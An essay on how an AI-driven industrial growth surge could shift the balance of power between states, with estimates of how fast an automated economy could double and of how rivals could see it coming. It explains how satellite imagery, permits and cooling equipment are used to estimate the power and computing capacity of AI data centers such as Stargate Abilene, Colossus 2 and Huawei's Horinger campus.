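# Visibility of an AI growth surge and the timing of rivals' responses

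## An AI growth surge and why rivals might act on it

An AI growth surge is economic and industrial growth far above historical rates, driven by AI doing work that people now do. Tom Davidson notes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that countries have lately doubled their output about every thirty years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Such an economy would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and robots to do much of the rest. No country is going through such a surge today. If one did and its rivals did not, the balance of power could shift within a few years. The rivals would have to decide how to respond, and their choice would depend heavily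 on what they could see and how early.

### Software and factories

Two feedback loops could drive a surge, and they look very different from abroad.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and produce a better system, which then does the next round of research faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the early stages may already be under way, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Most of this process runs in software, inside data centers. The resulting system is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and need not show to anyone.

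An industrial explosion is the same sort of loop in physical production. Automated factories build robots and machinery, which build more automated factories. This takes land, ore, transport and a great deal of electricity. It also leaves what analysts call physical signatures, which are traces that outsiders can observe, such as heat, cooling equipment, power lines or cleared ground.

The distinction between the two is not sharp, because software runs on hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calls AI's near-term economic footprint "strikingly physical" and estimates that a representative 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, a third of it for real estate and power infrastructure. A campus that size is hard to hide, but an observer who can count the campuses may still not know whether the AI systems running there are answering customers' questions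 or designing their own successors.

### Dominance without an attack

Rivals would most fear another actor gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Davidson's essay for Forethought explores an economic route to this advantage. If every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But with AGI, a country can turn output directly into more labor, so a larger economy may also grow faster and widen its lead. A country could reach dominance this way without acting aggressively toward anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block technological diffusion, the spread of its methods and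 machines to others by trade, copying or theft.

A country might fear being outgrown by a peaceful neighbor because the neighbor could turn its greater output into arms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this connection in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, where he expects growth to reach tens of percent a year and the leading economies to "trounce those behind" within a decade at most. Robot factories could then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Rivals would have reason to worry even if the leader had no such plans at the outset, because it could arm later, and a promise made today would not bind a government that had become ten times stronger.

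Rivals such as China can learn from public documents that the United States hopes for a lead. In January 2026 the president's Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether AI would bring a second Great Divergence, after the one in which industrializing nations pulled away from everybody else. The Council described the administration as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance". Most of the forecasts it collected are modest compared with a surge, because they assume that AI replaces only part of human labor, and it left AGI outside its analysis. But it also cited a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises to 45 percent a year if AI can do every human task.

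Davidson says twice that his essay sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily to stop one country from pulling ahead. This is a reasonable way to isolate the economics, but such intervention might decide whether the growth continues, since the leading country needs years to build undisturbed and its rivals could choose to interrupt it.

### How a surge differs from a secret weapon

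The usual model for a technology that upends the balance of power is a secret weapon, especially the atomic bomb that the United States built during the Second World War. An AI growth surge differs from the bomb in the size of its footprint, how the buildup proceeds, and where the threat comes from, though each difference needs some qualification.

The Manhattan Project, the US atomic bomb program, was large but took a small share of the national economy. It employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, which compares its plant, payroll and labor force to those of the car industry. A town of about 75,000 people grew up around the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. The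 Congressional Research Service (2009) put the project's funding in its peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, the physicist Reed used generation records to calculate that Oak Ridge consumed about 0.9 percent of the nation's electricity in August 1945, far less than the one-seventh often claimed.

AI already exceeds those figures, well before any surge. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports that US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells reached 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The increase is about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger relative to the economy than the American canal, railroad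 or highway booms, though this assumes that investors keep financing it. Reed's figures imply that Oak Ridge drew an average of 269 megawatts of electricity in its busiest month, about a quarter of the capacity of a single one-gigawatt AI campus. An industrial explosion would add factories, mines and power stations to the AI buildout.

An AI surge's footprint is far bigger, but a rival could still miss it, as Germany missed the Manhattan Project. That project leaked constantly. Its declassified official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Alex Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) concludes that if German intelligence had any inkling of the project, it neither developed the idea nor passed it to several of the country's leading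 nuclear scientists. In early 1945 German handlers sent a list of questions to an agent in America, not knowing that the FBI controlled his radio station. They asked where the Americans made their heavy water but asked nothing about enriching uranium. By then the Americans had built huge reactors in Washington State that used carbon instead of heavy water.

The Soviet Union did much better at detecting the same project. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody abroad was publishing on uranium fission any more and inferred that the Americans must be working on it. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet intelligence had agents' reports from that summer onward, which is why Stalin took the news so calmly when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon in July 1945. The project left the same evidence for both countries to find, but the Soviets had better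 spies and had thought to ask whether the Americans were working on fission. Wellerstein notes that German scientists believed they were ahead and did not check. Germany also lacked the satellites a modern rival has, so its failure is a better guide to how rivals misread evidence than to how hard evidence is to collect today.

An AI growth surge differs from the Manhattan Project mainly in that it yields usable strength at every stage, so a rival can watch the danger grow and need not infer it from a half-built plant. A bomb program that is two-thirds complete threatens nobody. The Manhattan Project did not test a bomb until July 16, 1945, three weeks before the first one fell on Hiroshima. The difference in length matters less. The project took five fiscal years, while a fully automated economy, if it really did double every year, would grow eightfold in three. A rival would then have less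 time from start to finish than the bomb project would have given it.

A surge also differs from the bomb in that the threat is spread across an economy rather than concentrated in one kind of device made at a handful of sites. There is no test date to watch for and no single plant whose loss would end the growth, and most of what an observer sees will be things that every country builds, such as warehouses, substations and machine shops. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". An intelligence explosion is more like the bomb, because fewer sites matter and the advantage might arrive suddenly. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could prove decisive, perhaps through hacking alone, before the leader had deployed the systems widely.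 A country could easily undergo both at once, with the slow, visible surge drawing attention away from the faster intelligence explosion.

### What a rival could do

The easiest response is to ignore the surge. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction if they lack concrete evidence. Yearly growth of 45 percent would be harder to dismiss, but policymakers might mistake the first year or two for an investment boom.

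A rival could also copy the leader's technology. Followers have often grown faster than leaders because they adopt what others worked hard to invent, and Forethought doubts that any country could stop foreigners from buying a chip or a robot and taking it apart. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, China steals the algorithms and outbuilds the United States in power and data centers.

A rival that controls an essential step in production could also impose an embargo, because no country makes everything that advanced industry needs. Semiconductor production in particular runs through many countries. A leading bloc could use embargoes against its rivals too. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips, and Davidson thinks extending those controls is the most likely way for a bloc to pull ahead permanently.

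Rivals could negotiate for limits on the surge, a share of its benefits or assurances about how the leader will use its strength. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and assurance between great powers over threats to attack each other's projects. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty fanciful, arguing that a state could break out of one too easily and would gain too much from it.

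Rivals could also turn to sabotage, short of open war, by launching cyberattacks or damaging equipment. Sabotage is central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals would respond to a bid for AI dominance by disabling the project. The last option is an armed attack on data centers or larger targets. AGI Rideout, a plan published by the American policy research organization RAND, fits none of these categories. It advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A country that was falling behind could do much the same.

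An attack on a surging economy would almost always be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A state fights a pre-emptive war because it believes an enemy attack is imminent or has already begun. It fights a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack is in prospect and it could wait. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and to their fear of the consequences. He expects the motive to be stronger when the decline is faster, when the state expects to end up further behind, and when a later war is more likely. A surge could make a rival's relative decline both fast and large even if the surging state does nothing but build. The distinction between preventive and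 pre-emptive war may blur in a crisis, when a state that fears for its nuclear deterrent could mistake a long-term shift for an immediate threat.

### Two claims about visibility

One view is that visibility is a safeguard. Rivals can see a boom in power stations and factories while it is under way, whereas they learn of a secret weapon only once it is built. They can therefore start their own buildout, restrict trade, or open talks while they still have something to bargain with. The leader, knowing that rivals are watching, has less hope of surprising them and more reason to offer terms. Aschenbrenner makes part of this argument but doesn't find it reassuring. He expects trillion-dollar computing clusters and soaring AI revenues to alert the Chinese leadership and set off an all-out effort to compete.

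The opposing view is that visibility is dangerous because it lets a rival strike in time. A rival that watches its position worsen from quarter to quarter can work out roughly when an attack will stop being feasible, and may prefer to act before then. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might hold back, chiefly nuclear weapons, but they also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They judge this especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. Their argument rests on theory and historical analogy, and it concerns the fast software loop more than the growth of factories. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treat the outcome as depending on several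 variables rather than on the technology alone.

Both arguments depend on early warning. They differ over what a government would do with it, which depends largely on whether the government thinks it can still catch up or reach an agreement that will last. A state confident of either has little reason to risk war. But if it expects to fall permanently behind and doesn't trust the leading state's promises, it might see the construction sites as a sign that it has limited time to act.

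## How fast an automated economy could grow, and what would grow first

The faster an automated economy could grow, the less time a worried rival would have to respond. Published estimates of its doubling time range from a few months to more than twenty years. Much of that range comes from disagreement among forecasters about whether machines will do every job involved in making more machines.

### Robots that pay for themselves

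The quickest way to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its price. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar start from an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under skilled AI direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates under six months from similar figures, and Binder, who assumes a mass-produced robot at $30,000, estimates six weeks.

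An economy could not double in five months, because a robot needs a factory, machine tools, steel and power to make another robot. Today's price of a robot covers only the use of an existing factory. Doubling the number of robots every few months would also require building new factories every few months. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate from five months to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year, since AI would also take over the engineering and management that make up part of a robot's cost.

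They put more weight on a calculation from the capital stock:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value that this capital adds in a year

US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital (the note misprints both as billions). If all of that output went into new capital, the stock would double in roughly two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of "1 year or less" depends on their guess that superhuman management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. Their appendix concludes more cautiously than the main text that doubling would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

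Before robot factories take over, Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage in which AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through phone cameras and advising them in real time. They estimate that this would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold gain in physical output: a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as office workers move into manual jobs. That estimate looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026), Binder cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he treats about a third of the spread between plants as something AI could close. Tenfold output would also require far more steel and electricity, which better advice to workers would not provide.

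Nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that can build almost anything, would come after the robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Carl Shulman had made the same kind of argument from biology in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, which gives doubling every few months as a conservative figure. Flies and rats are evidence that physics allows fast replication, but they provide very little evidence about when anyone could build machines that replicate that fast.

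Growth might also speed up as producers learn to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, based on other industries, that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit within six years.

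### What a whole economy needs to copy itself

A single ratio for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and construction firms that factories depend on. Binder includes them by using input-output tables, the government's accounts of what each of 402 US industries buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), the technical account behind Binder's article, adds data on the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. The core of the method is a balance, which in simplified notation reads:

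x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the stock of equipment and buildings needed per dollar of output. An economy growing at rate g must cover all three from its output. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest g when nothing goes to consumers, a problem the mathematician John von Neumann solved in general form.

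An automated economy could grow much faster than today's because it could put nearly all of its output into expansion. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old capital. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them, but an economy that can manufacture its workers doesn't have that limit.

The headline doubling time remains about one year after most of Binder's corrections, but it depends on how much people consume. The table shows his growth rates converted to doubling times, with each row adding one correction.

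| What the calculation includes | Plants used as today | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| + cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| + costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| + time to build and install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| + consumption at a typical savings rate | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

No one knows how much a country would save. Binder expects a military buildup or a race between powers to push savings very high, so the speed of a surge would depend partly on how threatened the country's leaders felt. Energy is the other weak point in the estimate. Creating the capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and in Binder's all-electric versions the economy takes about a year and a half to double. One of these versions relies on solar panels with four hours of battery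 storage, which Binder conceded was not enough when a reader challenged it in the comments on Part 1.

Part 3, by contrast, gives reasons to expect faster growth. Robots need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Nearly free labor would also make some older production methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Allowing for such changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. At that speed, the time it takes to construct buildings becomes the main limit on growth, and making the machines more productive helps much less.

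### Machine tools first, electricity last

These speeds apply to an economy that has already reorganized itself around growth. The US economy is far from that point, since it makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines that make machines. What a rival would see first depends on how the economy makes that transition.

Binder begins with a simple version in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026). Investors put a share s of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests all it makes and grows at rate g. If κ is the amount of capital behind each dollar of yearly output, the new sector matches the entire old economy after

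T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

The share of output invested, s, has little effect on the doubling time because it enters only through a logarithm. Investing 13 percent of output, roughly what Americans now put into physical capital, doubles the economy in about five years. Investing a thousandth of output doubles it in about twelve. In that slower case, the automated sector would be only about an eighth the size of the old economy three or four years before matching it, so a rival watching national totals could miss most of the buildup.

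The fuller model covers 71 sectors and holds people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and primary metals double within months, which is possible because they are tiny relative to what expansion requires. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of US output today and 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy, while primary metals go from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent. Construction follows somewhat later, with its share of output rising from about 5 percent to almost 20 percent. The number of robots starts near zero and passes 20 million around the fourth year if plants run around the clock.

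Electricity comes last, because the power industry is already large and expanding it takes a lot of capital. With plants used as they are now, utility output doubles after 4.3 years, again by year 6.2 and again by year 7.7. Running everything around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but allowing for construction time lengthens it to about four. If people also consume half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder treats electricity as the best single proxy for the size of the whole economy, which would also take several years to double.

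Binder expects the early stages to resemble an ordinary investment boom. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and building crews, prices of physical goods would rise, idle plants would reopen, and more people might take factory jobs. A rival that waited for national power generation to double before drawing conclusions would have lost about four years, and the next doubling would be only two years away. Watching data centers might also mislead it, since they make up only half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

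Two simplifications make this timetable a less reliable guide for an observer. The model assumes a planner who knows from the first day that full automation has arrived and invests accordingly, whereas real firms would hesitate. It also holds net exports fixed, but a real country short of machine tools would try to buy them abroad, so the foreign firms that make them might be the first to notice the surge.

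### Why a lead might widen

In Binder's calculation technology stands still, so the growth rate does not depend on an economy's size. A country that automates two years before an equal rival would have four times its output if both double yearly, and the ratio would then hold. Davidson's outgrowing argument, in the earlier essay for Forethought, needs something stronger. Output must raise the growth rate itself, by speeding up improvements in technology. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve:

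Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that all countries share. The economy grows at the rate kY, where Y is its current output, so doubling output also doubles the growth rate. If k is 0.05, a leader with an output of 2 starts out growing at 10 percent a year, and a follower with an output of 1 starts out growing at 5 percent.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
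|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.5 | 40 | 1.9 | 21 |

If both had grown at a steady 7 percent, the leader would have reached about 4 after ten years and the follower about 2, still a ratio of two to one. On the hyperbolic curve, the leader's output becomes infinite in year ten, so the equation must fail before then. Most of the divergence comes in the last two years, after a long stretch in which the gap looks manageable.

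The curve favors the leader, though, because it assumes that the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. That is the fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, in which output doubles one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate. A narrow lead also takes a very long time to become a large one. A bloc that began with 51 percent of world output against 49 would have to grow about 49-fold, or nearly six doublings, before it held three-quarters of world output.

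Davidson's first condition is that the leader must start with more than half of world output, because other countries can trade with one another and so grow as a single larger economy. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks AI could lift it past half, noting that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. The leader must also be willing to trade less, at some cost to itself.

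The hardest condition to meet is limiting the spread of AI to other countries. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials lie outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI shows German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the robots then multiply there. Unless the leading country's government stops such sales, much of the industrial explosion may happen elsewhere. Davidson is least sure about this part of the argument. Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would then catch up unless it had used its lead to claim most of the solar system's energy and materials.

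### Why most economists expect much less

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year. The survey also described a scenario in which, by 2030, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. In that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, a rate that would double output in twenty years. AI experts forecast 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

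The economists' main reason was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, to aging populations and trade wars, and to the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave the fast-AI world a 14 percent chance. Their 80 percent range for growth in that world in 2050 was wide, from 1 to 7 percent, but Binder's figures lie far outside it.

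Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen. The survey by Karger and colleagues only partly fits this. Experts disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. But the survey told them that the fast scenario described what AI could do, leaving open how widely it would be used. Many economists may have assumed that robots could run factories but that factories had not bought them.

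Jones and Tonetti (2026) object more formally in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest one limits total output. In their formula, if two equally important tasks are weak substitutes (an elasticity of one half), making one unlimited only doubles output. When they project past automation forward, growth reaches just 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, and only once machines have taken over the last tasks. Their numbers are preliminary and rest on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated each year, a step they call heroic.

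Binder argues that displaced workers would ease this kind of bottleneck by moving to the tasks machines cannot do. If machines could do all but one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula allows for some of this. In the two-task example, output quadruples if the freed workers all switch to the other task. Binder also notes that only tasks on the path from ore to new machines can hold back an industrial explosion. Childcare and singing may remain human work without slowing the factories. This is a good answer to the general worry about services, and it leaves far fewer possible weak links.

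Advanced chips are on that list. A commenter on Part 1 suggested that doubling cutting-edge chip production every year might be the hardest step. Binder replied that chipmaking is too small a share of total capital to matter much and that spending could make up for long lead times, but acknowledged not having studied it in detail. Input-output tables are poorly suited to settling the question because they record dollars for whole industries and cannot show that a single foreign supplier makes a machine nobody else can build. Chips therefore remain a serious possible bottleneck, especially for a country whose rivals could cut off its supplies.

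The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises another criticism, that earlier forecasts rely on endogenous growth theory, in which economies grow by investing in new ideas. One work it criticizes is Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which reviews whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. The criticism doesn't apply to Binder's calculation, which assumes no new ideas, but it applies more to Davidson's hyperbolic curve, because growth on that curve speeds up only if technology keeps improving.

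The remaining obstacles are regulation and slow adoption. Binder argues that a ban in one place would move the factories to a neighboring one, and that some country would always accept them for the profit. This makes a permanent worldwide stop unlikely, but permits and lawsuits could still hold back a large country for years. Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the tables show what machines could do if owners and governments let them, and the economists mostly doubt that owners and governments would.

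Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion ever happens, but an extra three years before the first doubling could be most of the time a rival has to respond.

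## What satellites, permits and power demand reveal about AI data centers

Data centers would be only a small part of an automated economy, but outsiders already track them from public evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, keeps the most detailed free record. Its record now covers 99 AI data centers, with estimates of each one's power, computing capacity and cost. Any government can read these estimates, so a rival could know at least this much.

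### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Analysts usually begin their search for a data center with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A data center can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, but cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation help distinguish it.

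The cooling equipment is also the best outside clue to how much computing a building holds. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to get rid of. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They then estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

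IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At full load, a whole facility needs about 20 percent more than its IT power if it belongs to a company like Google or Amazon, and about 40 percent more otherwise. A second formula converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking

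Analysts seldom know which chips a building contains, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip to get the building's computing capacity. Epoch expresses this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Estimates are usually less precise, and Epoch expects those of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts at first mistook air-cooled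 condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### A worked example in Texas

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* compares six estimates of the total power each building needs, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the paper uses 147. It puts the IT power of each building at 103 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at roughly two kilowatts apiece. Each GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so a building provides about 127,000 H100-equivalents. The whole campus has 824 megawatts of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

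From the cooling units alone, analysts could only have put the Abilene campus between about 590 and 1,150 megawatts, given the usual margin of error. Company statements narrowed this range considerably. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or 103 each. The match between Oracle's figure and the analysts' estimate is less impressive than it looks, because Crusoe, which developed the campus, had already reported the same figure per building.

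Images were more useful for timing. They showed land clearing at the end of May 2024, sixteen months before the first building was fully running and about twenty-nine months before the whole campus was. But a building can look finished before it does any computing. The third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, yet Oracle wrote in April that 200 megawatts were operational, which suggested that only the first two were running. Epoch therefore dated the start of the next two to late May. It counts the final two as running since November, a date extrapolated only from how long an earlier building took.

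### What each kind of evidence adds

Ordinary optical images are best at showing construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and recent images that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checked a developer's public claims against satellite images. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not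 appear to be nearing completion until around August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase. A rival relying on press releases would have thought the site was months further along than it was.

In the study's other case, xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October showed 12. A new substation at the site was roughly as large as a neighboring one rated at 150 megawatts, so the study estimated that it could supply about the same amount, and the local utility's announcements confirmed the estimate.

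Thermal images can show whether a site is running. Epoch sometimes gets them from drones, but a foreign government could not easily fly a drone over a rival's data center. Satellites may soon provide them instead. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters. According to the Federation's study, this should be fine enough to pick out useful heat signatures from buildings and equipment, but the study did not test it. For now, sharp optical images offer some clues, such as water vapor above a cooling tower, cars outside, or colored smears where fan blades were turning.

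Permits and grid connections can reveal plans for a data center before anyone clears the land. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators. The application lists the number and power of the generators, and often includes blueprints and the number of buildings. Utilities and grid operators also announce large new customers. But companies can change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Backup power is also becoming a worse guide to total power demand, because the largest sites increasingly install much less of it than they would need at full load.

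Satellite images, permits and power demand can reveal a very large AI data center while the site is still mostly bare ground. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (July 2026) describes a Texas campus where land clearing began in August 2025. The campus had no computing capacity yet, and Epoch did not know how it would be cooled, but its projected IT power was 1,400 megawatts, more than any AI data center in Epoch's database has today.

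### The largest sites and how fast they grow

The five sites with the most IT power in the database are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

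Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. The figures also go out of date within weeks. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts. It projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

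According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest site's power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. That record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and Colossus 2 now has about 18 times as much. Computing has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt, so a rival that tracked only electricity would underestimate how fast computing was growing.

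Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, though some of the dates were projections. Colossus 2 is near the fast end. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 2025 and the first working cluster of chips to October, less than eight months later. Analysts counted 121 chillers that September, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later stated in a stock market filing that the first cluster used about 210 megawatts.

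### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

China's sites are harder to measure. Epoch's most detailed attempt covers a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably contains no powerful AI chips. The other two have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

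Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that only 170 megawatts are in use, because reports from the area suggest that only about 76 percent of server racks are occupied, and one of the four buildings showed no sign of operating. Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's chip sales that the three running buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

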